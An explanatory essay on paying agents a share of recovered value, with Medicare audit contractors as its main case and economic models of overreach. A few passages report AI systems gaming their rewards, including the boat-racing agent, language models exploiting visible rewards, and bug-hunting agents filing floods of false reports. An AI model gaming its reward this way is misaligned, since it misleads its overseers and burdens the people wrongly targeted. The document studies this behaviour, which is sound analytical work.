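# Paying Only for Recovered Value: Evidence from Auditors, Tax Farmers and Bounty Hunters, and Lessons for AI Rewards

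## What it means to pay only for recovered value

Paying for recovered value means giving an agent a share of the money it recovers for someone else, and little or nothing more. The agent may be a firm that looks for overpaid bills, a private collector who has bought the right to collect a tax, or a customs officer who keeps part of a seizure. Such arrangements are very old, and governments still make new ones. Similar arrangements have recently appeared in AI, where some companies earn a share of the savings their software finds and some developers score their systems by the number of faults the systems report. In every case, the agent gains when it succeeds but loses little when its mistakes harm someone else.

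### An auditor on 12.5 percent

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, hires private firms called recovery audit contractors (RACs) to look for errors in bills it has already paid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* (2009), each firm works for a contingency fee, a percentage of the amount recovered, and gets no other funding under the contract. When the program went national in 2009, the four firms' fees ranged from 9.0 to 12.5 percent.

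In an invented example, Medicare pays a hospital $10,000 for an inpatient stay, and the auditor is the firm whose fee is 12.5 percent. The auditor reads the medical record, decides that the patient did not need to be admitted, and reports the whole $10,000 as an overpayment. Another Medicare contractor collects the money, and the auditor receives $1,250. If the hospital appeals and wins, Medicare returns the $10,000 and the auditor returns the $1,250. The auditor's repayment is a fee refund, which is the return of a fee when an appeal reverses the finding that earned it. CMS's *Statement of Work (SOW)* (2025), the contract for three of the five current audit regions, requires the refund after a reversal at any level of appeal. It also delays the fee until the first two levels are finished or the hospital's chance to appeal has passed.

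In economic terms, Medicare is the principal, the party that sets the pay and whose aims the agent should serve. The auditor is an optimizer, meaning any person, firm or AI system that adjusts its behavior to raise the measure that determines its pay or guides its training. Here the measure is dollars collected and kept, a recovered-value metric, which counts the money or other value an agent takes back or stops from going out.

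An auditor that refunds its fee loses only the cost of the review. Making it lose more would take a reversal penalty, a charge on top of the refund. And it refunds the fee only if the hospital contests the finding. If the hospital decides that $10,000 is not worth contesting, a wrong finding earns the same $1,250 as a right one.

### What the fee counts

A review can end in four ways, since the payment was either proper or improper and the auditor either demands it back or lets it stand. With the same $10,000 and the same 12.5 percent, they look like this:

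| Outcome | Effect on Medicare and the hospital | Auditor's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Valid finding made: the payment was improper and the auditor demands it | Medicare regains $10,000 | $1,250 |
| Wrong finding made: the payment was proper and the auditor demands it | The hospital loses $10,000 it had earned, or spends time and money to keep it | $1,250 if the finding stands, $0 after a reversal |
| Valid finding missed: the payment was improper and the auditor lets it stand | Medicare stays $10,000 out of pocket | $0 |
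| Payment correctly left alone | Nobody loses anything beyond the cost of the review | $0 |

The last column is zero for three different events: a missed error, a correct decision to do nothing, and a wrong finding that the hospital got reversed. The auditor has a reason to avoid misses, because each one forgoes $1,250, but no matching reason to avoid wrong findings. When a payment was proper, leaving it alone earns nothing, and demanding it back earns either nothing or $1,250. Ignoring the cost of the work and of defending an appeal, the demand never earns less. How strong this incentive is for a real firm depends on those costs and on the odds of reversal, which a simple model can make exact.

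A metric like this is one-sided because it rewards successes but carries little or no penalty for errors that harm someone else. It encourages overreach, which means claiming value that the rules do not entitle the principal to recover. The harm can be mundane. Provider groups told Congressional Research Service analysts that practices had to copy records for several requests in a few weeks, and that solo practitioners sometimes closed their offices to answer an audit. These burdens do not appear on the auditor's invoice, even when the audit turns out to have been mistaken.

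The fee also gives no reward for preventing errors, because an error that never happens leaves nothing to recover. Yet CMS's public page on the audits, *Medicare Fee for Service Recovery Audit Program*, gives their mission as finding and collecting wrong payments so that CMS can act to prevent future ones. Little of that prevention happened during the trial that preceded the national program. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in its testimony *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting* (2010) that CMS and its claims contractors had left uncorrected 35 of the 58 most significant weaknesses behind the wrong payments. Those 35 represented $231 million. The fee does not explain the neglect, because correcting the weaknesses was CMS's job and not the auditors'. But the auditors had no financial incentive to see them corrected, and each correction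 would have removed a source of future fees.

Congress' *Use of Recovery Audit Contractors*, the statute behind Medicare's recovery audit program, lets contractors be paid "only from amounts recovered". GAO's *Claim Review Programs Could Be Improved with Additional Prepayment Reviews* (2016) explains that this rule generally keeps these auditors from checking bills before payment, because Medicare can't recover money it hasn't yet paid. Yet checking early protects more money. Each year from 2007 to 2010, Medicare classified as uncollectible roughly 6 to 9 percent of the overpayments its reviewers had identified, and pursuing the rest took staff and paperwork that an early denial avoids.

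From 2012 through 2014, CMS used a waiver to get around the rule. It let auditors in 11 states review certain bills before payment, for a fee based on the amount denied, and its officials considered this a success. GAO advised making such reviews possible permanently, but it still lists that advice as open because, as of January 2026, CMS had not asked Congress for the authority. A fee on denials rewards stopping bad payments, but it doesn't address the other gap, because a wrong denial adds to the total just as a wrong recovery does.

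### Why principals choose it anyway

Governments know that such pay has critics, but they have decent reasons for using it. The plainest is that it needs no budget up front. GAO notes that CMS can review more bills without asking for more money, because the auditors' fees come out of recovered funds rather than appropriations. That is a strong attraction for an agency that paid 1.2 billion bills in fiscal year 2014, made an estimated $46 billion of those payments incorrectly, and could have people review fewer than 1% of the bills.

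Effort is also hard to observe. CMS cannot watch a nurse read a chart, and a report of "no error found" looks the same whether the nurse read the chart closely or skimmed it. Medicare's older contractors had cost-based contracts that covered their expenses but allowed no profit. According to the Congressional Research Service, CMS judged them by how quickly and efficiently they paid bills, not necessarily by whether the payments were right. Paying a percentage of recoveries avoids this problem because a firm that skims charts earns less.

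*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) restates a limiting case of this idea from economics. If the agent knows a project's costs better than the principal does, does not mind risk and has enough wealth, the principal can do no better than to sell it the whole project for a lump sum and let it keep everything the project yields. The agent then has every reason to work well. Tax farming, the sale of the right to collect a tax, is close to a literal version. But the result holds only if nothing besides the yield is at stake, and when a hospital or taxpayer is wrongly charged, their loss enters the yield only as income to the agent.

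Recoveries are also easy to count. *Programs to Identify and Recover Erroneous Payments to Contractors* (2003), a guidance memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), defines a recovery audit contingency contract as one that pays the contractor a portion of the amount recovered, generally a percentage. Bank deposits show that amount, but checking whether the auditor was right takes a second reviewer, and nobody records what an appeal cost a small clinic.

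A number that is this easy to produce tends to be used to justify the program. GAO reported that in 2013 and 2014 the auditors identified $14 of improper payments for every dollar they cost, compared with $7 for a contractor on ordinary cost-based pay. The amount Medicare finally keeps can differ from the amount identified. *Memorandum on Finding and Recapturing Improper Payments* (Obama, 2010) said that using specialists paid on contingency "has worked effectively" and ordered agencies to expand such audits. It raises the possibility of agency targets for increasing recoveries but mentions none for accuracy.

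Hospital and physician associations asked CMS to replace the percentage with a fixed annual payment for a defined job. The facts behind their complaint are compatible with those behind the government's enthusiasm. A contingency fee can bring in a great deal of money that a salaried reviewer would have missed, and it can also produce wrong findings that such a reviewer would not have made. The two sides disagree about which effect is larger, and the fee generates good data only on the money recovered.

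### Why an AI agent is in the same position

The table barely changes if an AI agent does the auditor's job. Such agents are commonly trained with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores what the system does and training shifts the system toward whatever scored well. If the score is money recovered, savings found or faults reported, a wrong finding that nobody catches scores as well as a right one, and holding back scores zero. An agent can have the same incentives without such training if the company that operates it earns a percentage and tunes the product to match.

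Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the reward function as a kind of contract. Contracts and reward functions both leave out situations that the drafter did not foresee or could not describe, and they call the resulting errors in rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

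The paper also contrasts human agents, who have their own interests, with AI agents, whose goals come from their designers. In principle, an AI agent's goals should therefore not conflict with its designer's, but they can when it is trained on the reward as written and the designer wanted something else. Human contracts also rely on law and custom to fill their gaps. An audit firm that wants to stay in business has reason not to reject every bill, whatever its fee schedule rewards. Software has that restraint only if it acquired it in training. Current language models learn a fair amount of it from human writing and safety training, so it is not obvious in advance whether they would overreach more or less than people do.

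Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model the neglected side of the table mathematically. They adapt a 1991 model by Holmström and Milgrom in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In their version, a job has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behavior. The agent gives a quality that the evaluation omits only a share 1 − λ of its true weight. At λ = 0.8, an agent treats unmeasured error prevention as if it mattered a fifth as much as it does. Every measured quality keeps a larger share of its weight, so effort shifts toward the measured qualities. The model fits missed prevention well but fits overreach less well, because in overreach the measured quantity itself rises when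 the agent does harm.

A current example is *GBQA* (2026), a benchmark in which language models look for bugs in games. Its main score is recall, the share of known bugs that at least one of the agent's reports correctly describes. False reports don't lower the score. On a game with 100 known bugs, an agent that files 50 reports and finds 40 of the bugs scores 40 percent, while an agent that files 2,000 reports and finds 41 scores 41 percent. The designers chose recall deliberately, arguing that an undetected bug may reach customers, while human reviewers can filter out spurious reports efficiently. That is reasonable as long as the reviewers can keep up. But *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the open-source project curl closed its bug bounty for good after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent.

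The general principle is called Goodhart's law. A proxy metric that becomes a target for optimization "ceases to be a good measure" (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026). More training does not necessarily help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of some classic safety tests, each with a visible reward and a hidden one that represented what the designer wanted. Training directly on the visible reward widened the gap between the two, because the models settled early on strategies that already earned reward and did not discover safer ones. The pattern held for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, but frontier models also gamed the tests without extra training.

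### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of evidence is enough to show how much overreach one-sided pay produces in practice. Theory can show the direction of the incentive and what would reverse it, but not how strongly people respond. Medicare's audit records contain large counts of recoveries and reversals, but they don't distinguish a wrong finding that no one appealed from a right one. CMS has also changed its auditors' pay, which allows a comparison of results before and after, though anything else that changed at the time could also have affected them.

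Natural experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because a rule or an accident applies the incentive to some hospitals or police departments but not to similar ones. A randomized trial among tax collectors in Pakistan went further by assigning incentive pay at random, but it covers only one tax in one place. Tax farming and bounties have no control groups, but there are long records of how principals changed the terms after seeing the results. For AI itself, a Medicare pilot that began in 2026 pays technology companies for spending they avert, but it is still very new. Laboratory experiments can vary the scoring rule for an AI model and hold everything else fixed, which no government has done with its auditors.

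## What theory predicts, with a worked example

Whether an auditor profits from demanding $10,000 back from a hospital depends on five numbers. Let V be the amount the auditor claims, f its fee as a share of that amount, and c the cost of preparing and filing the claim. Let q be the auditor's estimate of the probability that the claim is valid, and d the probability that an invalid claim is reversed. Assume for now that valid claims are never reversed and that the auditor cares only about its average profit.

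### When it pays to file

An auditor that keeps its fee even after a reversal earns fV − c on every claim, regardless of the probability q. Its income doesn't depend on whether the claim is right, so it files whenever the fee exceeds the cost of filing.

A fee refund brings q in. The auditor now loses its fee if the claim is wrong and the hospital wins a reversal, which happens with probability d(1 − q). Its average profit becomes

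fV[1 − d(1 − q)] − c.

A reversal penalty of P dollars takes off a further d(1 − q)P. The auditor files as long as what remains is above zero.

Keep the $10,000 claim and the 12.5 percent fee, and let filing cost $100. Suppose that hospitals appeal 40 percent of wrong claims and win 70 percent of those appeals, which makes d equal to 0.28. (The filing cost and the appeal figures are invented.) The auditor's average profit per claim is then:

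| Chance that the claim is valid | No refund | Fee refund | Fee refund plus a $6,964 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,150 | $800 | −$1,150 |
| 50% | $1,150 | $975 | $0 |
| 90% | $1,150 | $1,115 | $920 |
| 100% | $1,150 | $1,150 | $1,150 |

Under a refund, a claim the auditor knows is wrong still earns $800 on average, because 72 percent of such claims stand. For the refund alone to make that claim unprofitable, hospitals would have to overturn 92 percent of wrong claims. They appeal only 40 percent, so they couldn't reach that rate even if they won every appeal.

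The refund deters some weak claims when they are small. On a $1,000 claim, the fee is $125 and filing costs $100, so the auditor needs at least a 29 percent chance of being right to break even.

At a penalty of about $6,964, a claim with a 50 percent chance of being right breaks even for the auditor. Fifty percent is the natural cutoff for a principal that minds a dollar wrongly taken from a hospital as much as it values a dollar rightly recovered. For any other cutoff q*, the penalty is (fV − c)/[d(1 − q*)] − fV. A penalty of about $2,857 stops only the claims that the auditor knows are wrong. To stop every claim with less than a 90 percent chance of being right, the penalty must be about $39,821, or four times the claim.

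A penalty also gives the auditor a financial reason to read more carefully. Suppose a claim is 50 percent likely to be valid and a second look at the chart would settle the matter. Under a refund, the second look is worth nothing, because the auditor would file either way and at worst hand back its fee. Under the $6,964 penalty, the auditor would not file without checking. The second look is then worth up to $575, because half the time the auditor finds a valid claim and earns $1,150, and half the time it drops the claim and loses nothing.

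Real firms also have reputations, contracts that come up for renewal, and employees with consciences, all of which work like an unwritten P. If an auditor turns down claims it knows to be wrong when its contract requires only a refund for reversals, it is acting as though each reversal cost it at least $2,857.

### Mistaken appeals and cheap filing

People who decide appeals sometimes uphold invalid claims and sometimes overturn valid ones. If an appeal overturns a valid claim with probability e, the total chance of reversal is d(1 − q) + eq. When e is 0.1 and the penalty stays at $6,964, a certainly valid claim earns the auditor about $329 on average instead of $1,150, and the auditor's cutoff for filing rises from 50 percent to 78 percent. Lowering the penalty to about $4,803 restores the cutoff, but a certainly valid claim then earns only about $545. At the original penalty, the auditor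 won't file any claims once e passes 0.14.

The gap between d and e lets a penalty sort valid claims from wrong ones. If appeals overturned both equally often, a penalty of any size would only be a tax on filing. A principal that wants to rely on penalties therefore has to pay for accurate appeals.

The filing cost also matters, because it discourages the auditor from challenging small bills. Suppose there are 1,000 bills of $500 each and 50 are improper, but the auditor can't tell which. The fee is $62.50 per claim, so the auditor files none if filing costs $100. Software that reads charts might cut that cost to $1. Under a refund, each claim would then earn about $45 on average, so the auditor would file all 1,000. Medicare would recover the $25,000 it was owed, but hospitals would lose $342,000 they had earned, even after their successful appeals. That probably understates the loss, since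 a hospital is less likely to appeal a $500 claim than a $10,000 one.

As c approaches zero, a refund stops screening claims, because any claim with some chance of standing is worth filing. A penalty still works, but it has to be somewhat larger, about $7,679 on the $10,000 claim. When filing is free, a penalty of 77 percent of the amount claimed keeps the cutoff at 50 percent for claims of every size.

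### Should enforcers keep the fine?

Economists analyzed much of this in the 1970s, using offenders rather than hospitals. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed letting private firms investigate and prosecute crimes. Landes and Posner (1974) explain in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that, under this plan, a firm that won its case would keep the whole fine and a firm that lost would pay the defendant's legal costs.

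The main attraction of letting enforcers keep fines was protection against bribes. A salaried officer gains by taking $5,000 to overlook a $10,000 fine, but an enforcer who keeps the fine would lose $5,000 by doing so. Becker and Stigler also considered punishing enforcers for misconduct, but they favored the approach that "rewards success", as quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021).

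Their loser-pays rule is a reversal penalty, and the filing condition shows how much it depends on accurate courts. Suppose the enforcer keeps the full $10,000 and filing still costs $100. If only 28 percent of wrong cases fail, the defendant's costs must reach about $25,357 before the enforcer drops a case it knows is wrong, compared with $1,000 if 90 percent fail.

Garoupa and Klerman (2010) show in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* that if an enforcer's reward is less than the fine, the enforcer and the offender can both gain from a bribe, and if it is more than the fine, enforcers have a reason to pay people to commit offenses. An auditor's 12.5 percent fee is far below the full amount recovered. The auditor would earn $1,250 for recovering a $10,000 claim, so a hospital could secretly pay it $2,000 to ignore the claim, and both would come out ahead.

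Landes and Posner objected to the proposal on different grounds. Catching offenders is expensive, so it is cheaper to deter them with a high fine and a low chance of being caught. If an offense does $1,000 of harm, a $10,000 fine that one offender in ten pays deters as well as a $1,000 fine that every offender pays, with much less policing. A public agency can set the high fine and stop at catching one offender in ten, but private firms paid $10,000 per catch keep adding investigators until a catch costs that much, which is more enforcement than is best for society.

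That result assumes enforcers never err. When Landes and Posner drop the assumption, they note that the private enforcer earns its money "regardless of the actual guilt or innocence of the accused". It can invent an offense, prosecute the wrong person or talk somebody into a crime. It can also see a crime being attempted and wait until it is completed, when the fine is bigger. The auditor with no stake in preventing billing errors is in much the same position as the enforcer that waits.

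They still doubted that framing would be common, since a true case is normally cheaper to prove than a false one. This is plausible for a criminal trial, where the enforcer must prove its case before it is paid. In a recovery audit, however, the auditor's finding starts the collection, and the hospital has to spend money to reverse it. A false claim is then about as cheap to file as a true one, and it fails only if the hospital contests it.

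Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, found that private enforcers can also do too little. They have to cover their costs from fines, but when an offense is very harmful, the best policy deters almost everyone and leaves few people to fine. A monopolist has a further reason to hold back, because catching offenders more often deters others and leaves it fewer to fine. In Polinsky's numerical example, no bounty induces a monopolist to catch more than half of offenders. Competing firms each ignore their own effect on the number of offenders, so a well-chosen bounty can bring enforcement to the best level, or very close to it.

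The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Polinsky's example with equal costs, private firms enforce too much when the damage is low and too little when it is high. A recovery auditor might likewise pursue too many bills and do too little to eliminate billing errors.

*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) centers its model on wrong accusations. In this section's notation, an officer gains by framing an innocent person if (1 − d) times the reward exceeds d times the fine for framing. The same condition determines whether an auditor gains by filing a claim they know to be wrong, if filing is free and the fee is refunded. With a $1,250 reward and d at 0.28, the fine must be about $3,214 to stop the framing.

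They also explain why false accusations weaken the incentive to obey the law. If offenders expect to pay $1,000 on average and innocent people expect to pay $200, obeying the law saves only $800. Similarly, a hospital that expects auditors to challenge its proper bills has less to gain from billing properly. In their model, the best reward is either low enough to prevent framing or high enough to prevent bribery, but usually can't do both.

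To deter framing itself, they propose fining the officer as much as he can pay. That is safe only if the officer's honest work doesn't suffer. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, model an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and may take bribes. They find that raising the penalty for corruption can increase pollution, because bribes, though a bad way to motivate an inspector, do give him a reason to look for it. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that society should eliminate corruption, which means paying for the monitoring some other way.

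*How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* describes a similar trade-off for police. Stronger penalties for wrongful arrest reduce false arrests but allow more crime. But where officers face very little accountability, increasing it reduces both false arrests and crime, because weak penalties also lead to careless investigations. The auditor's second look at the chart works the same way.

### The work that nobody measures

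These models mostly concern an agent with one task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), whose model Wang and Huang adapted for AI, covers jobs with several tasks. A teacher, for example, can work on basic skills, which tests measure, or on curiosity and reasoning, which they don't.

For an agent that does not mind risk and does some of each task, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

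B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ describes how far the two compete for the agent's effort, and it is zero when they don't compete. Suppose an auditor's measured task is finding overpayments and the unmeasured task is checking that they are real. If a little more checking is worth twice as much as a little more finding, and the ratio is one half, the best bonus for finding is zero. If checking is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative bonus.

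They also prove that a fixed wage beats any bonus if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part and effort moves freely between the two parts, because any bonus pulls all of the agent's effort to the measured part. The case for the wage holds only where people are willing to do a fair amount of work for flat pay and divide it as the employer asks.

Strong incentives make sense again when the agent bears the consequences. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where a franchisee keeps at least 90 percent of sales while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive pay. The franchisee has little to gain from running down the business because the franchisee would bear the loss. An auditor owns no part of the hospital it audits, but a reversal penalty makes the auditor bear some of the hospital's loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting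 the job, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and someone else does the rest.

### Why the biggest claims are often wrong

Even a scrupulous auditor will overreach if it simply pursues the bills that look most overpaid. Its estimate of each overpayment contains some error, and the largest estimates tend to be too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects to gain 0.85 on average, even though the option is worth zero.

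The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, though more slowly than the original paper reported. For true values spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives 0.54 instead of the paper's 0.22. The disappointment also grows with the number of options. The highest of 1,000 worthless options would look worth about 3.2. Cheap filing therefore makes the curse worse, because an auditor that can scan every bill chooses from many more estimates, each with its own error.

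Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate toward the average for its kind, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. Suppose the overpayments on some class of bill average $200 with a standard deviation of $500, counting underpaid bills as negative, and the auditor's errors have a standard deviation of $1,000. If both follow a bell curve, bills that the auditor estimates were overpaid by $3,000 were overpaid by $760 on average. An auditor on a contingency fee gains nothing by making this adjustment unless it loses something when its findings are reversed.

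### What the evidence can test

Several predictions follow, and some of them could easily turn out to be wrong:

- A fee refund by itself should barely change which large claims agents file. A penalty, or a real threat to future business, should reduce filing and raise the accuracy rate, which is the share of sampled findings that an independent reviewer agrees with. It will probably cost some valid recoveries too.
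- Claims should cluster where the amounts are large and the other side seldom fights back.
- When filing gets cheaper, agents should file more claims, and the added ones should be smaller and weaker.
- Agents should show little interest in fixing the causes of the errors they find.
- Among similar bills, the claims that look largest should shrink most on review, even when the auditor is honest.

The overturn rate, the share of appeals that the appealing party wins wholly or partly, is a poor test of most of these predictions. If hospitals appealed only wrong claims and won 70 percent of those appeals, the overturn rate would be 70 percent whether auditors were wrong on 1 claim in 100 or on 90.

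Theory also predicts that contingency pay should beat a salary where wrong claims seldom stand, because there the fee motivates effort with the least harm. If 95 percent of wrong claims were reversed, refunding the fee would alone be enough to make an auditor lose an average of $37.50 on a claim they knew was wrong, while a valid claim would still earn $1,150. Bills that Medicare paid twice are close to this case, because anyone can check the finding and a wrong one is easy to undo. Contingency pay should do well on those, and much worse on claims about whether a patient needed to be in the hospital.

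## Medicare recovery auditors: what they recovered and how often they were reversed

Medicare's recovery auditors have worked for contingency fees since 2005, and CMS has published counts of what they collected and how many of their findings were overturned on appeal. The counts show fairly clearly where the auditors looked for money to recover, but they are much less useful for judging how often the auditors were wrong, because the two official measures of error, the accuracy rate and the overturn rate, imply very different error rates.

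### From a paid bill to a demand letter

An auditor can review bills that Medicare paid within the past three years. It searches the payment data for likely errors, but CMS must approve each new type of review before the auditor uses it widely. CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare for Fiscal Year 2014* describes three kinds of review. In an automated review, the auditor finds the error from billing data alone. A semi-automated review starts the same way, but the provider (the hospital, doctor or supplier that sent the bill) can submit documents to defend the bill. In a complex review, a clinician or a trained coder reads the medical record.

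Nearly all the money comes from complex reviews. In fiscal 2014 (October 2013 through September 2014), automated reviews accounted for 46 percent of the overpaid bills but less than 3 percent of the dollars. They brought in about $127 a bill, compared with about $4,392 for complex reviews.

According to CMS's *Appendices* for fiscal 2022, providers sent in 323,517 of the medical records that auditors requested, and the auditors found a payment error in 34 percent of them. For the rest, the provider had to answer an audit and the auditor earned no fee. CMS limits how many records an auditor may request from a provider every 45 days, which gives the auditor a reason to choose the bills most likely to earn it a fee.

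If the auditor finds an overpayment, it writes to the provider with its reasons. The provider can ask for a discussion and send more documents, and sometimes the auditor withdraws the finding. Otherwise the regional claims contractor, the firm that processes and pays Medicare's bills, sends a demand letter. If the provider doesn't pay, the contractor typically starts deducting the money from future payments 41 days after the letter.

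A provider that disagrees has five levels of appeal:

| Level | Who decides | Time to file | Time meant for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claims contractor | 120 days | 60 days |
| 2 | A separate contractor that handles only appeals | 180 days | 60 days |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | 60 days | 90 days |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | 90 days |
| 5 | A federal district court | 60 days | No deadline |

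In 2014, a hearing before a judge required at least $140 in dispute, and a court case required at least $1,430. An appeal delays collection only during the first two levels. If a hospital loses both, Medicare can collect the money while the hospital waits for a judge, so delays at the third level cost the hospital more than they cost Medicare.

### The rise and the fall

The program began as a trial in six states from March 2005 to March 2008. In its evaluation of the trial, CMS counted just over $1 billion in corrected payments. Congress ordered a permanent national program in December 2006, before the trial ended, and CMS signed contracts with four firms in 2009.

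Recoveries started slowly. *Latest Recovery Auditor report sent to Congress* (2013), from ACDIS, an association of hospital documentation specialists, puts corrections at $92.3 million in fiscal 2010 and $939.3 million in fiscal 2011. Recoveries peaked in fiscal 2013. According to Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*, the auditors collected $3.65 billion in overpayments that year and returned $102.4 million to providers that Medicare had underpaid. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare RAC 2013 results* puts the increase over 2012 at $1.35 billion. Later figures come from CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2015*, *Recovery Auditing in Medicare for Fiscal Year 2016* and *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025).

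| Fiscal year | Overpayments collected |
|---|---|
| 2011 | $797 million |
| 2012 | about $2.3 billion |
| 2013 | $3.65 billion |
| 2014 | $2.39 billion |
| 2015 | $360 million |
| 2016 | $404 million |
| 2022 | $465 million |
| 2024 | $382 million |

At the peak, the auditors collected about $36 in overpayments for every dollar in underpayments they returned to providers. There may have been less underpayment to find, since providers have their own reasons to avoid billing too little. CMS also pays the auditors a percentage of the underpayments they find, so the ratio alone doesn't show that they were biased toward finding overpayments.

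The collapse after 2013 had two main causes. CMS barred the auditors from questioning whether patients admitted on or after October 1, 2013 had needed to be inpatients, and Congress later extended the ban. CMS attributes most of the fall in 2015 to this ban. Bidders' legal protests also delayed the contracts that were to replace the auditors' old ones. Auditors could not send new record requests after February 2014, and when CMS let them restart that August, it allowed mostly automated reviews.

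Large recoveries did not coincide with fewer errors in Medicare's payments. The Senate Aging Committee noted that the estimated share of improper payments in traditional Medicare rose from 8.5 percent in fiscal 2012 to 10.1 percent in fiscal 2013, the year the auditors recovered the most. A spokesperson for a coalition that supports the auditors cited the same 10.1 percent as a reason to keep them. By fiscal 2024, when the auditors recovered about a tenth of their peak amount, the rate had fallen to 7.66 percent. Dollars recovered are therefore a bad proxy for the error rate, though too much else changed in between for these figures to establish how the auditors affected it.

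### Why short hospital stays became the target

Suppose a patient comes to the emergency room with chest pain, stays one night and goes home. The hospital can bill the stay as an inpatient admission or as outpatient observation, and the inpatient bill is usually much larger. An auditor reading the chart a year or two later may accept that the patient needed care but decide that outpatient care would have been safe. The auditor then reports the entire inpatient payment as an overpayment.

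This kind of finding was close to ideal for a firm paid a percentage of what it recovered, because the sums were large, such stays were common, and the rule depended on a doctor's judgment that a reviewer could always second-guess. Medicare also took back more than the difference between the two prices, because until CMS changed its policy in March 2013, a hospital that lost its inpatient payment could generally rebill for only a few of the services it had provided. The American Hospital Association sued over the earlier policy in November 2012, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

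Auditors began reviewing short stays in fiscal 2011. In fiscal 2013, more than 94 percent of the overpayments they collected came from inpatient hospital bills, and many of the largest categories involved short stays. The program had come to depend heavily on these stays. After the ban, inpatient collections fell from $2.02 billion in fiscal 2014 to $225 million in fiscal 2015, which accounts for 88 percent of the total drop in collections.

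Theory predicted that auditors would pursue large amounts from parties that seldom contested the findings. The auditors did pursue large amounts, but hospitals contested the findings often. In fiscal 2014, first-level appeal decisions on bills to Part A, the part of Medicare that covers hospital stays, equaled 87 percent of that year's overpayment findings on such bills. The refund rule may explain why this didn't deter the auditors. Even if hospitals contest nine findings in ten, a finding can still be worth making if it usually survives and the auditor loses only the fee when it doesn't.

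The rules were also not clear enough to settle such cases quickly, and CMS rewrote them in August 2013. Under the new rules, an admission would generally qualify for inpatient payment if the doctor expected the patient to need a stay crossing at least two midnights. Hospitals and auditors could now count midnights, but payment still depended on what the doctor had expected.

### Three percentages for the same year

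Snell cites CMS figures for fiscal 2013 showing that providers appealed 30.7 percent of overpayment findings, that 18.1 percent of appeals succeeded, and that 9.3 percent of all findings were overturned on appeal. These figures are inconsistent, because multiplying the first two gives an overturn rate of about 5.6 percent of all findings.

The middle figure, 18.1 percent, counts appeal decisions rather than audit findings. Providers filed first appeals on 500,629 bills, but all the levels together issued 836,849 decisions, of which 151,645 favored the provider. If 100 hospitals each lost at the first level and won at the second, they would add 200 decisions and 100 reversals, so the overturn rate would be 50 percent even though every hospital won. JD Supra's *CMS Issues 2013 RAC Report to Congress* warned at the time that this counting method probably skewed the figure.

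The 151,645 reversals equal 9.3 percent of the roughly 1.63 million findings, which is the figure CMS gives. They equal 30 percent of the 500,629 first appeals, which is closer to the chance that a provider who kept appealing would eventually win.

The 9.3 percent is the number of reversals issued in 2013, many of them on older findings, divided by the number of findings made in 2013. Because findings were growing quickly then, it understates the share of 2013 findings that proved wrong. The same calculation for fiscal 2014 gives 25 percent, with 182,856 reversals against 730,126 findings. The rate rose because the auditors made fewer than half as many new findings that year while appeals of old ones kept arriving, not because they had become nearly three times less accurate.

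It is safer to look at one level at a time:

| Who decided | Decisions, fiscal 2014 | For the provider | Decisions, fiscal 2022 | For the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims contractor | 432,075 | 23% | 57,466 | 42% |
| Separate appeals contractor | 337,248 | 21% | 12,444 | 36% |
| Judge | 29,339 | 42% | 8,764 | 30% |
| Appeals Council | 479 | 1% | 18 | 0% |

The first-level figure for 2022 comes from 24,269 decisions wholly or partly in the provider's favor. Judges dismissed about a quarter of the appeals in both years, often because the provider had withdrawn, which makes the judges' figures misleadingly low. Among appeals decided on the merits, providers won 58 percent in 2014 and 40 percent in 2022.

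The 2022 tables appear to be the latest detailed ones. CMS's report for fiscal 2024 lists $486.6 million in overpayments identified and $382.2 million recovered, most of it from hospital outpatient bills, but gives no overturn rates.

Reversals account for a larger share of dollars than of findings. In fiscal 2022, CMS subtracted $115.7 million for first-level reversals from $464.7 million in collections, or a quarter of the total. That is about $4,800 for each reversed finding, compared with an average of $2,200 for each overpaid bill collected. Reversed findings were therefore larger on average, as the optimizer's curse predicts. The same would happen if providers chose to appeal the larger bills, and we can't tell from the tables which explanation is right. After also subtracting underpayments, fees and administrative costs, Medicare kept $220.7 million, or 47 cents of each dollar collected.

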